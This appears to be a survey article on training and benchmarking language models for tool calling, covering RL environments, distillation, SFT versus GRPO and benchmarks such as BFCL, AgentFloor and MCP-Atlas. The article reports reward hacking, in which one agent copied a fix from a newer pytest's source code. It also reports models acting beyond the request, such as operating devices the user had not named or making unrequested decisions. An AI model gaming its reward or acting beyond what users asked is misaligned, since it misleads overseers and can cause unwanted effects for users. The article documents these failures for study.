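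Xiaomi built its environments for office work in a similar way, using local imitations of business software that could be reset after every attempt. A language model explored each environment and wrote tasks for it. Each task has a list of yes-or-no checks. Code verifies facts such as a value in a database, while a language model judges open-ended content. Some checks test for damage, such as changes to files unrelated to the task.

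In each step of reinforcement learning (RL), MiMo-V2.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, for a total of about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Programming made up 68% of the tasks and general tool use 12%. The RL run cost $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. The model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run.

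A cheaper approach is to use one language model for several roles in training. For *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a model for business use, a single frozen helper model played the customer, imitated tools when no real system was available, and judged the result. The reward was the judge's estimate of how much of the request the model being trained had resolved, or 0 if that model had made the same call twice in a row. The judge could count a question about a customer's data as resolved only if the answer relied on a successful tool call. The drawback is that an error in the helper model's understanding could affect the customer, the tools and the score at once.

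### When the reward teaches the wrong lesson

Rewarding a successful outcome reinforces everything the model did to reach it. If an agent writes two malformed calls and then solves the task, GRPO makes the malformed calls more likely too. To avoid this, Xiaomi marks the tokens in calls with broken markup, invalid names or malformed arguments. Training ignores the marked tokens in successful attempts and penalises them more heavily than the other tokens in failed ones.

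The model can also get the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Xiaomi gave one agent an old copy of pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, and asked it to repair a bug that appeared on Windows. The agent installed a newer version of pytest and looked for the fix in its source code. Every tool call was valid, and the repair might well have passed the tests, but the agent hadn't solved the problem.

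Xiaomi's team removed leftover solutions from its environments, blocked network access and set a "hack agent" to look for other ways to cheat. They repeated this until the hack agent could no longer find any. During the final runs, cheating that the graders caught earned no reward and stayed below 2% of attempts, but they may have missed some.

In other cases, a model learns to avoid its tools. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares two RL methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With the older method, ReTool, accuracy on the training tasks rose while the model increasingly answered without tools. The proposed method assigns credit differently, and the model trained with it kept using tools and did better on new tasks. A developer who tracked only training accuracy could have missed the difference.

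Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to hand parts of a task to other agents. The model could take a shortcut by doing everything itself, which would be slow, or by launching many agents without dividing the work sensibly. To discourage both, Moonshot AI added bonuses for launching agents and for subtasks those agents finished, then reduced the bonuses to zero during training so that only the quality of the final result counted. On a benchmark of broad web searches, delegation raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5.

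Even a reward that works as intended can have side effects. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and links this to the model's training on long, difficult tasks. The company advises developers to state any firm limits in the prompt.

### Combining several trained models into one

Kimi K3's RL stage produced nine complete models, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's summary of Moonshot AI's technical report. Each model covers one of three areas (general tasks, agent tasks or coding) at one of three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot AI then trained a single model to combine their abilities.

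The technique is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model attempts a task, and the teacher for that kind of task assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes another model trained this way, gives the score for a token as

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

with a limit on how large or small it can be. Suppose the student writes "celsius" with a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6. The score is log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes that token more likely. If the teacher had given it less than 0.2, the score would have been negative. IQuest-Q1's developers scored the tokens in tool calls but not those in the tools' results, which the student didn't write.

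Training a student model to match its teachers gives it feedback on every token, whereas an outcome reward gives one number for an attempt that may contain dozens of tool calls. But the student will also tend to pick up its teachers' recurring mistakes.

Practice on this scale needs many computers for the agents to use. According to codepointer, Moonshot AI created more than 51 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. It used virtual machines because agents had crashed or frozen lighter sandboxes. Moonshot AI graded the agents' work in a disposable copy of the sandbox so that grading couldn't alter the original. It also varied the agent harness between groups of tasks, as Xiaomi and DeepSeek did.

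### Does SFT or RL work better?

The large developers use both methods, and their reports rarely isolate the effect of either. Laskar and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a smaller scale. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on xLAM, ToolACE, Glaive or a mixture, with up to 20,000 examples from each. For each model and training set, they compared SFT, GRPO, and SFT on half of the data followed by GRPO on the other half. They tested every model on 1,000 unseen examples from each dataset and counted an answer as correct only if it contained all the expected calls.

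The table gives the average accuracy over the six sizes, in percent, calculated from their results.

| Training data | Test on xLAM: SFT / GRPO | Test on ToolACE: SFT / GRPO | Test on Glaive: SFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 26.0 | 44.1 |
| xLAM | 87.8 / 83.2 | 25.8 / 28.2 | 42.5 / 44.4 |
| ToolACE | 75.3 / 62.6 | 30.5 / 27.0 | 43.8 / 44.3 |
| Glaive | 64.8 / 76.5 | 23.2 / 28.0 | 46.7 / 46.3 |
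| Mixture | 82.5 / 81.6 | 30.2 / 29.3 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings. GRPO was best in two and the combination in one, all on Glaive. SFT also improved on the untrained model in all 18, by up to 20 points. One would expect this from imitation, since SFT directly copies the patterns particular to each dataset.

GRPO did best in 29 of the 54 settings where the training and test datasets differed, against 19 for SFT and 6 for the combination, but its average lead over SFT was less than one point. In 18 of these settings, the model had trained on the mixture, which contains examples from every test dataset. Without those 18, GRPO did best in 25 of 36 settings and led by 1.4 points on average, so its advantage is a little clearer when the test data is unfamiliar.

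The average is small, but some of the individual differences are very large. Among 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on Glaive and tested on xLAM, GRPO led by 29 points. Among 4-billion-parameter models trained on ToolACE and tested on xLAM, it trailed by 34. More than half of ToolACE's examples need no call, and the reward gives full marks for making none, so GRPO may have taught some models to skip calls too often. That would lower their scores on xLAM, which always requires a call. This explanation is a guess, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did not have the problem.

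Training on the wrong dataset can make a model less accurate. After SFT on Glaive, average accuracy on xLAM fell from 73.7% to 64.8%. Laskar and colleagues suggest that Glaive's narrow format, mostly with single calls, transfers poorly. The drop was concentrated in small models, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model falling from 68.1% to 43.5% while the 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly. GRPO on the same data raised the average to 76.5%, so the harm came from imitating the examples rather than from the examples themselves. Training on the mixture of datasets avoided this drop and came close to the best single dataset on every test, which makes it the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know what requests to expect.

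The SFT results also depend on a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights, the trained model uses W + sBA, where B and A are much smaller tables and s is a fixed number. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and the setting that Laskar and colleagues used, B and A together have about 262,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. They compared LoRA with training all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model:

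| Dataset for training and test | Untrained | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% |

Training all the weights left the model worse than before on two of the three datasets. Laskar and colleagues conclude that LoRA better preserves what the model already knew. They describe LoRA only for SFT, so part of SFT's lead over GRPO may be due to LoRA.

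All six models belong to the Qwen3 family, so the results may not hold for others. Laskar and colleagues tested LoRA against full training at only one size, and they didn't equalise computation between methods, though GRPO uses much more per example. The results also don't show that large developers are wrong to use SFT and then RL, because each stage of the combination had only half the data in this comparison, and the reward compared calls with a reference answer. In Kimi K2's or MiMo-V2.6's training, the model acts, receives the result and tries again, which it can't learn to do from a fixed set of reference calls.

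### What developers disclose

Even detailed reports on large models are usually published without the training data. Moonshot AI described how it made the training examples for Kimi K2 but did not release them with the weights. For Kimi K3, codepointer found that the public code for running sandboxes contains no reinforcement learning code.

Xiaomi published some of its environments and the programs that score attempts in them, as well as its RL software, logs of the training run and a smaller 9-billion-parameter model on which others can try the method. Its report also gives the cost, the learning rate and the mix of tasks. Some of the training tasks came from requests by Xiaomi's employees and from data licensed from vendors, both of which would be difficult for outsiders to obtain.

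Smaller projects are easier to reproduce. Laskar and colleagues used only public datasets, published their full reward and training settings, and ran each training job on a single machine with eight GPUs.

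## How do open and proprietary models compare on single calls and short tasks?

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models excelled at single calls, while memory and long tasks remained open challenges. Differences between leading models on single calls are therefore small, and they depend heavily on how a test grades answers.

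### How BFCL grades a call

BFCL turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and each argument and its value below, and compares the tree with the expected answer. Comparing the text character by character would reject correct answers, because the same call can be written in several ways.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test for another evaluation program, includes a question about a loaded die. The chance of a six is 60%, and the user wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function that takes the number of trials (n), the number of successes (k) and the probability of success (p). The expected call has this tree:

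```
calc_binomial_probability
├── n: 20
├── k: 5
└── p: 0.6
```

Here is one call that passes and one that fails:

```python
calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, k=5, n=20)    # pass
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60.0)   # fail
```

The first lists the arguments in a different order, which doesn't change the tree. The second has the right function, argument names and types, so it satisfies the schema, but 60% is 0.6 and not 60. (BFCL grades this particular item by running the call, but comparing trees gives the same two verdicts.)

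The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026), which follow BFCL's standards, are strict. An answer must include every expected call and argument, spelled exactly, with no invented arguments, and one wrong value fails the whole answer.

Grading is harder in multi-turn conversations because a model can reach the right result in more than one way. For *Forethought* (2026), three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing answers that BFCL and other tests had marked wrong. Some of these BFCL answers worked, but were formatted differently from the reference answer or included a setup step that it left out. Nobody has independently audited the review, and it doesn't report the number of grading errors for each model, so their effect on the rankings is unclear.

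### How version 4 calculates the overall score

The current version of BFCL combines five scores. EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, the guide to another program that runs the test, gives the formula:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance

*TOUMAII* (2026) reports every part of the overall score for Granite 4.1 3B, a small open-weight model from IBM, so that score makes a good worked example.

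| Part | What it tests | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Searching the web and using a memory | 17.28 | 40% | 6.91 |
| Multi-turn | Conversations, some with a missing function or argument | 23.00 | 30% | 6.90 |
| Live | Single requests from real users | 76.54 | 10% | 7.65 |
| Non-live | Single requests written for the test | 87.04 | 10% | 8.70 |
| Irrelevance | Requests that none of the tools can serve | 75.97 | 10% | 7.60 |
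| **Overall** | | | | **37.76** |

The last three parts have only 30% of the weight but account for almost two thirds of Granite's points. The overall score gives more weight to abilities that models still lack, so two models that are equally good at single calls can have very different overall scores.

Granite's agentic score is the average of 33.55 for memory and 1.00 for web search. The web search result isn't meaningful, because that part needs an outside search service and *TOUMAII* excludes it from its evaluation. If Granite had matched its memory score on web search, its overall score would have been 44.3. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the test's documentation, warns that summary scores count any part that wasn't run as zero. An overall score from outside the official leaderboard can therefore be several points too low for reasons unrelated to the model.

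The separate scores are more informative. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3-32B got 95.8% on simple Python calls, 63.5% on basic multi-turn conversations and 16.1% on one of the memory tests. A model can score well on irrelevance even if it is bad at calling tools, because the right answer is to make no call. In the same paper, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialised in mathematical proofs, had largely lost the ability to call tools and got only 10.8% on simple Python calls, but it still got 95.8% on the non-live irrelevance test.

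### What the leaderboard can still show

In a September 2026 copy of the official leaderboard, the proprietary Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.5 overall and the open-weight GLM-4.6 scored 72.4. This gap of about five points is smaller than the 6.5 points Granite may have lost because a search service was not used.

Both models are out of date. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Z.ai has released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The scores also can't be used to compare Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with GPT-6 Astra, because all three came out after Gorilla's March 2026 release of the test software. The leaderboard is still useful for comparing older models under one procedure, and anyone can download the test and run it on a newer model.

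Single-call scores may no longer track general ability. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 proprietary models on 309 single-turn items from BFCL version 4. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 81.9% right, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 72.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 86.4%, ahead of its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, at 84.5%. Each score has a margin of error of about four or five points, so the difference between the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the 9.7-point drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol is less likely to be.

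The format explains at least part of that drop. When GPT-5.6 Sol called the functions from a short Python script instead of in the usual JSON, its accuracy rose to 82.8%. The model could evidently work out many of the calls it got wrong in JSON. Patel and colleagues used their own scoring program and tested no open-weight models, so their percentages can't be compared with Qwen3-32B's.

JSON calling also became unreliable when one request needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave calls out at around 70, but with a script it made all 100 that the largest request needed.

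### AgentFloor: small open models against GPT-5

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) directly compared open-weight and proprietary models on 30 tasks written for the study. The tasks fall into six tiers of increasing difficulty, from following instructions without tools to planning under constraints that apply throughout. They share eight tools, such as one that looks up a record and one that submits a decision, and a small in-memory database. No task depends on a live website, so the conditions were the same for every model.

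One study tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters in 16,542 runs. The models had to use native tool calling, so a call written as ordinary text didn't count. To pass, a run needed the right final answer and the required sequence of calls, with no invented tools or repeated identical calls.

The main comparison is between GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B, the open-weight model with the highest overall score. The table gives their pass rates and the 95% interval for the difference, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the results.

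| Tier | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without tools | 100.0% | 80.0% | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) |
| One call | 100.0% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0.0 to +6.7) |
| Two calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) |
| Choosing a path based on a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) |
| Combining several sources | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) |
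| Long planning | 0.0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |
| **Overall** | **60.0%** | **59.6%** | **+0.4 (−5.1 to +5.8)** |

Before the analysis, Karmakar and Chatterjee decided to call two models equivalent only if the results ruled out a difference of more than 10 points in either direction. Gemma and GPT-5 met this standard overall and on single calls. They didn't meet it on the three middle tiers, where each interval spans more than 30 points. GPT-5 had only 45 runs on each of those tiers, spread over five tasks, so the test could have missed a large difference in either direction.

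The overall tie is also partly due to the tier without tools, where all nine of GPT-5's failures came from one task, summarising an incident. GPT-5 paraphrased the report in technical terms that didn't match the grader's keywords. Karmakar and Chatterjee blame the model, since smaller models passed the same task, but a human reader might well have accepted GPT-5's summaries. GPT-5 leads by 56.7% to 53.3% on average across the five tiers that involve tools.

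GPT-5 beat Gemma on long planning, but it didn't beat Ministral-3 8B, which passed 16% of its planning runs, with an interval that overlaps GPT-5's. None of these models was reliable on such tasks.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is no longer a frontier model. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, so AgentFloor shows a small open-weight model matching a proprietary flagship about eight months older.

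### How large a model does each tier need?

Karmakar and Chatterjee also looked for the smallest open-weight model that was reliable on each tier. They counted a model as reaching a target only if the lower end of its 95% interval reached it. Ministral-3 3B was the smallest to reach 80% on single calls. None reached 80% on two calls in sequence, though Qwen3.5 2B reached 70%. On the three hardest tiers, none reached 60%.

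Model size predicted scores poorly within this range. Ministral-3 14B got 24% on single calls, compared with 84% for the 8B model from the same family. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, got 93% on single calls but only 16% on two in sequence. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch between that model and its tool template, in which case the low score reflects the setup more than the model.

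### What a completed task costs

AgentFloor's cost figures divide the cost of a run by the share of runs that pass. On a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer, Gemma took an average of 9.6 seconds per run. At an assumed cost of $0.50 an hour for the machine, that gives

9.6 / 3,600 × $0.50 = $0.0013 per run  
$0.0013 / 0.599 = $0.0022 per passed task

GPT-5 cost $0.033 per passed task at OpenAI's listed prices, about 15 times as much as Gemma. It also took 41 seconds per passed task, compared with 16 for Gemma.

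On a rented cloud GPU at $2.50 an hour, Gemma's cost rises to $0.011, a third of GPT-5's. This figure equals the Mac's running time multiplied by the higher hourly rate, so it is probably too high if the GPU is faster. But the Mac and GPU figures both count only the seconds spent on a task. A machine that sits idle for most of the day costs far more per task than one in constant use, whereas OpenAI charges only for what a customer sends and receives.

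Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than proprietary ones. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on took a minute and a half and cost $0.062 per passed task on the cloud GPU, nearly twice as much as GPT-5, and had a lower pass rate. Granite 4 3B cost $0.00046 per passed task on the Mac but failed 60% of its runs, so it saves money only if the application can detect the failures and recover from them cheaply.

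### Fixes that help one model and not another

Gemma and GPT-5 failed the planning tasks in different ways. GPT-5 usually stopped early. In 39% of its runs it stopped after at least two successful calls, and in another 24% it planned but made at most one call. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and made up a tool in 36%.

As a result, no single fix helped every model. Ministral-3 8B often did all the work on one purchasing task and then wrote its answer as text instead of submitting it. Adding an instruction that it must call the submission tool raised its passes from none of the runs to all of them. The same instruction did not help Gemma, GPT-5 or two other models, which failed before they reached the submission step. Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's passes on the purchasing task from one in nine to four in nine, but the model made little use of the extra steps on other tasks.

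On two-call sequences, switching off Qwen3's reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's pass rate by 12 points but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's by 12. All four models that were told to plan first, then act, then submit did worse with that prompt. Ministral-3 8B lost 33 points because it often wrote a careful plan and never carried it out. A developer can't assume that a prompt tuned for a proprietary model will suit its open-weight replacement.

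### A test against newer proprietary models

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent proprietary models. It tests five kinds of model call in Wactorz, an open-source home-automation program, using the device lists of a real household and a real office. Here are the accuracies of the best all-round local model, Gemma 4 26B, and two proprietary models.

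| Step | Cases | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request | 36 | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Choose a type of action | 28 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Control the devices | 116 | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Write its code | 50 | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| **All** | **280** | **90.7%** | **89.6%** | **95.4%** |

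Only the gap in writing code is statistically significant. Gemma's failures there were concentrated in a few functions specific to Wactorz that work differently from common Python code.

Controlling devices is the step most like ordinary tool calling. The model reads a long list of devices and writes the exact set of commands, and a single extra command counts as a failure. Gemma and Claude Sonnet 5 differed on five cases, and Sonnet was right in all five. If each of those cases had been equally likely to favour either model, the chance of all five favouring the same one would have been 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. This is just above the usual 5% threshold, and Kasnesis and colleagues suspect that the test was too small to confirm a real difference.

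Some smaller models made a more dangerous error and operated devices that the user hadn't named. Gemma 4 E2B did this 87% of the time when the site didn't have the requested device. Constrained decoding wouldn't have solved this, because 53 of the 70 commands that models wrote for impossible requests named a real device that the user hadn't asked for. Qwen3.5 0.8B made the opposite error and returned an empty list for every request. It still scored 34% on this step because doing nothing was correct in 39 of the 116 cases.

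Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the system in one of the buildings and had a person judge the results of 46 requests. The system succeeded on 40 when Sonnet handled every step, 39 when Sonnet only planned and wrote code and local models did the rest, and 36 when local models did everything. The mixed setup cost 28% as much as the all-Sonnet one. When asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened, in a home without a door sensor, the all-Sonnet system switched on every light in the house, a mistake the cheaper setups avoided.

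### Do specialist models still beat general ones?

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models fill in a call's arguments when told which function to use. The researchers' own benchmark, ParamBench, has 1,022 items based on 81 cloud-networking functions. In one of the hardest items, the user reports slow database queries between 3:00 and 9:00 Beijing time. The model has to find the database's ID in the result of an earlier call, pick three measurements that fit the symptoms and convert the times to UTC.

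In a preliminary check of seven leading models, only 2.1% of failed calls broke the schema. Nearly all the others had wrong values.

Yu and colleagues also converted six existing benchmarks to the same task. They compared four specialist models with Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size that used its native tool calling. The table shows the share of calls in which each model got every argument correct after seeing three examples. It also includes one large open-weight model and two proprietary ones.

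| Benchmark | Best specialist | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParamBench | 33.1% (Hammer2.1) | 23.2% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| NESTFUL (nested calls) | 7.8% (Hammer2.1) | 10.8% | 36.6% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Seal-Tools | 60.6% (Hammer2.1) | 52.2% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| xLAM | 74.2% (Hammer2.1 and xLAM-2) | 70.0% | 83.4% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| BFCL | 43.1% (ToolACE-2.5) | 53.2% | 63.5% | 63.8% | 61.6% |
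| API-Bank | 42.4% (ToolACE-2.5) | 41.8% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 37.8% (ToolACE-2.5) | 36.6% | 45.9% | 45.3% | 42.5% |

The BFCL scores here don't match the official ones because the task is different and leaves out parallel calls. The three large models' scores on BFCL and ComplexFuncBench also come from fewer items than the small models' scores.

A specialist beats Qwen3-8B on five of the seven benchmarks, though not always the same specialist, and two of the leads are about a point or less. Qwen3-8B averages 41.1% across all seven, and the best specialist, Hammer2.1, averages 40.8%. Qwen3-8B has its biggest lead on BFCL, where it scored 53.9% without examples, slightly higher than with them. None of the five small models scored above 10.8% on nested calls, where one call's result supplies an argument for the next.

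So an off-the-shelf specialist no longer has a general advantage over a good general model of the same size. The comparison may even overstate how well the specialists do against current general models, since Qwen3-8B has newer successors. AgentFloor included one very small specialist, FunctionGemma, which failed every run, while Qwen3 0.6B, about twice its size, passed 44% of the single-call runs. However, Google recommends fine-tuning FunctionGemma before use, which AgentFloor didn't do.

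Among the large models, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages 59.9%, compared with 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.8% for GPT-5.4. These scores are the clearest evidence that large open-weight models can match proprietary ones at filling in arguments. They don't measure whether a model chooses the right tool, and longer tasks with real servers are harder.

Specialising a model for one set of functions can still help. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on just 150 labelled BFCL examples. The tuned model scored 69.2%, 16 points more than the ready-made Qwen3-8B. Part of such a gain may come from learning the benchmark's answer format.

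They raised the score further with a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal state just before it writes a value and estimates the probability that the value will be right:

probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers representing the internal state, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The fine-tuned model answered 250 unlabelled requests several times each, and the probe selected the answers that were probably correct. The base model scored 73.1% on BFCL after training on these answers and the labelled examples. However, a probe works well only on the kind of data it was trained on, so each new domain needs its own probe.

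More tool-call training can also make a model worse. In *TOUMAII*, researchers trained Granite 4.1 3B further on eight separate sets of 50,000 tool-calling examples, and its overall BFCL score fell every time, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model's multi-turn score rose from 21.9% to 26.6% after fine-tuning, but its score for recognising requests that no tool could serve fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on the non-live part of the test.

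## How do they compare on long tasks with many tools?

Even rare errors compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100) if its errors are independent and it never repairs them. Under the same conditions, an agent that is 99.9% accurate per step will succeed 90% of the time. If the first agent repairs half of its errors, its success rate rises to 61%.

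This arithmetic treats every step as equally hard, which is rarely true. Gemma 4 26B matched GPT-5 on AgentFloor's single calls but passed none of its long planning runs.

### Succeeding every time

Someone who lets an agent cancel bookings needs it to get the same request right every time, not just on average. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task. For one task it equals p^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Here are two invented agents:

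| | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| Agent B: always passes 80% of the tasks and never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These agents have the same ordinary pass rate, but Agent B is much easier to use because a developer can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

Testers estimate pass^k by running each task more than k times. If an agent succeeded in 6 of 8 runs, then 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 is 21%. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Agent A's pass@4 is 99.8%, which is useful to a programmer who can test four answers and keep one, but doesn't help a customer whose booking the agent has cancelled by mistake.

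### A customer with a problem and a policy to follow

τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, tests an agent in conversation. A language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what has gone wrong. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy that it must obey.

In the telecom part of the test, the customer has to act too. If a customer's phone has no data connection, for example, the agent can check the account with its own tools, but only the customer can see whether the phone is in airplane mode. The agent therefore has to ask, explain what to do and interpret the reply. The test then checks whether the problem is solved. In settings such as airline bookings, an agent can also fail by being too helpful, for example by granting a refund the policy rules out.

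Current scores on τ²-bench are hard to find because testers have moved on to other benchmarks. *AI Model Evaluations*, the catalogue of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, labels the telecom test as legacy. It also labels as legacy a newer relative, τ³-Banking, in which the agent must search a bank's large, disorganised knowledge base before it acts. Moonshot AI listed 12 agent benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3, and none was from this series.

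*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 27% on τ³-Banking, 15 points more than GLM-5.1. The score is not a pass^k figure, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks GLM-5.2 would pass every time.

### MCP-Atlas: 1,000 tasks on real servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 proprietary and three open-weight models on 1,000 tasks that use 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each task.

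In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. They also ask for the start date and locality of whichever of their own campaigns had the highest engagement rate. The request names no tools. The agent has 12 tools but needs only three: one to search for papers, and two to find and query a database in Notion, a workplace app. The other nine include plausible distractions, such as tools for searching Slack messages. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate, which makes the task harder.

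On average, a task offers 15 tools and needs four of them, and the experts' solution takes about ten steps. Nearly all tasks need tools from at least two servers.

The agent can take any route, since only its final answer counts. A language model compares the answer with a list of factual claims and gives 1 for each claim that the answer fully covers, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 otherwise. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. The Castleman task has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie, the dates and the localities. An answer that leaves out the localities passes:

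(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.80

An answer that gets the paper right but mentions only one of the three campaigns might earn half marks on each of the other claims and fail with a score of 0.70. A passing answer is therefore mostly right, but it may still omit something the user asked for.

All models had the same prompts, tools and limit of 100 calls, but each used the calling method its provider recommends. The table shows some of the results. A dash marks an unreported time.

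| Model | Pass rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 82.2% | 121 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 71 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | — |
| **GLM-5.1 (open-weight)** | 75.6% | 149 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 130 s |
| **GLM-4.7 (open-weight)** | 58.1% | 42 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 84 s |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 194 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 27 s |

Each pass rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so GLM-5.1 is statistically tied with GPT-5.5 and clearly behind Muse Spark. GLM-5.1 also took about twice as long per task as Claude Opus 4.7. The third open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored below 65%.

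Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Bandi and colleagues had three models grade every answer, and each tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 came second when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, but fifth, behind GLM-5.1, when Claude Opus 4.6 was. The order near the top is therefore unreliable, though GLM-5.1's place among the leading models doesn't depend on one judge.

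### Why the agents failed

Bandi and colleagues also used a language model to diagnose the roughly 6,900 failures. It attributed 36.7% to tool calls and 63.3% to errors of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early or combining results wrongly. Multiplying these shares by each tested model's failure rate gives the number of tasks per 100 that the model failed for each reason.

| Main cause of failure | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Muse Spark |
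|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed arguments | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong tool | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| No tool call | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| No recovery from a tool error | 7.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Misunderstood task | 7.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Results combined wrongly | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Stopped too early | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Other | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| **All failures** | **41.9** | **24.4** | **20.9** | **17.8** |

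Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, Z.ai nearly eliminated failures from choosing the wrong tool or stopping early, and cut failed recoveries by two thirds. GLM-5.1 still fails as many tasks because of malformed arguments as GLM-4.7 did. Its failures closely resemble those of Claude Opus 4.7, with no category differing by more than about a point. Muse Spark outperforms GLM-5.1 mostly because it is better at writing well-formed arguments and combining results correctly.

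Some proprietary models did worse on basic steps. OpenAI's o3 Pro, for example, called no tools in 40% of its failures, although the tasks were designed to need outside information.

### Later models on MCP-Atlas and two harder tests

Moonshot AI ran newer models on the public half of MCP-Atlas for Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 and reported results for two other tool-use tests. Scores are percentages.

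| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, public half | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 73.2 | 59.9 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| AutomationBench | 30.8 | 12.9 | 29.1 | 29.7 |

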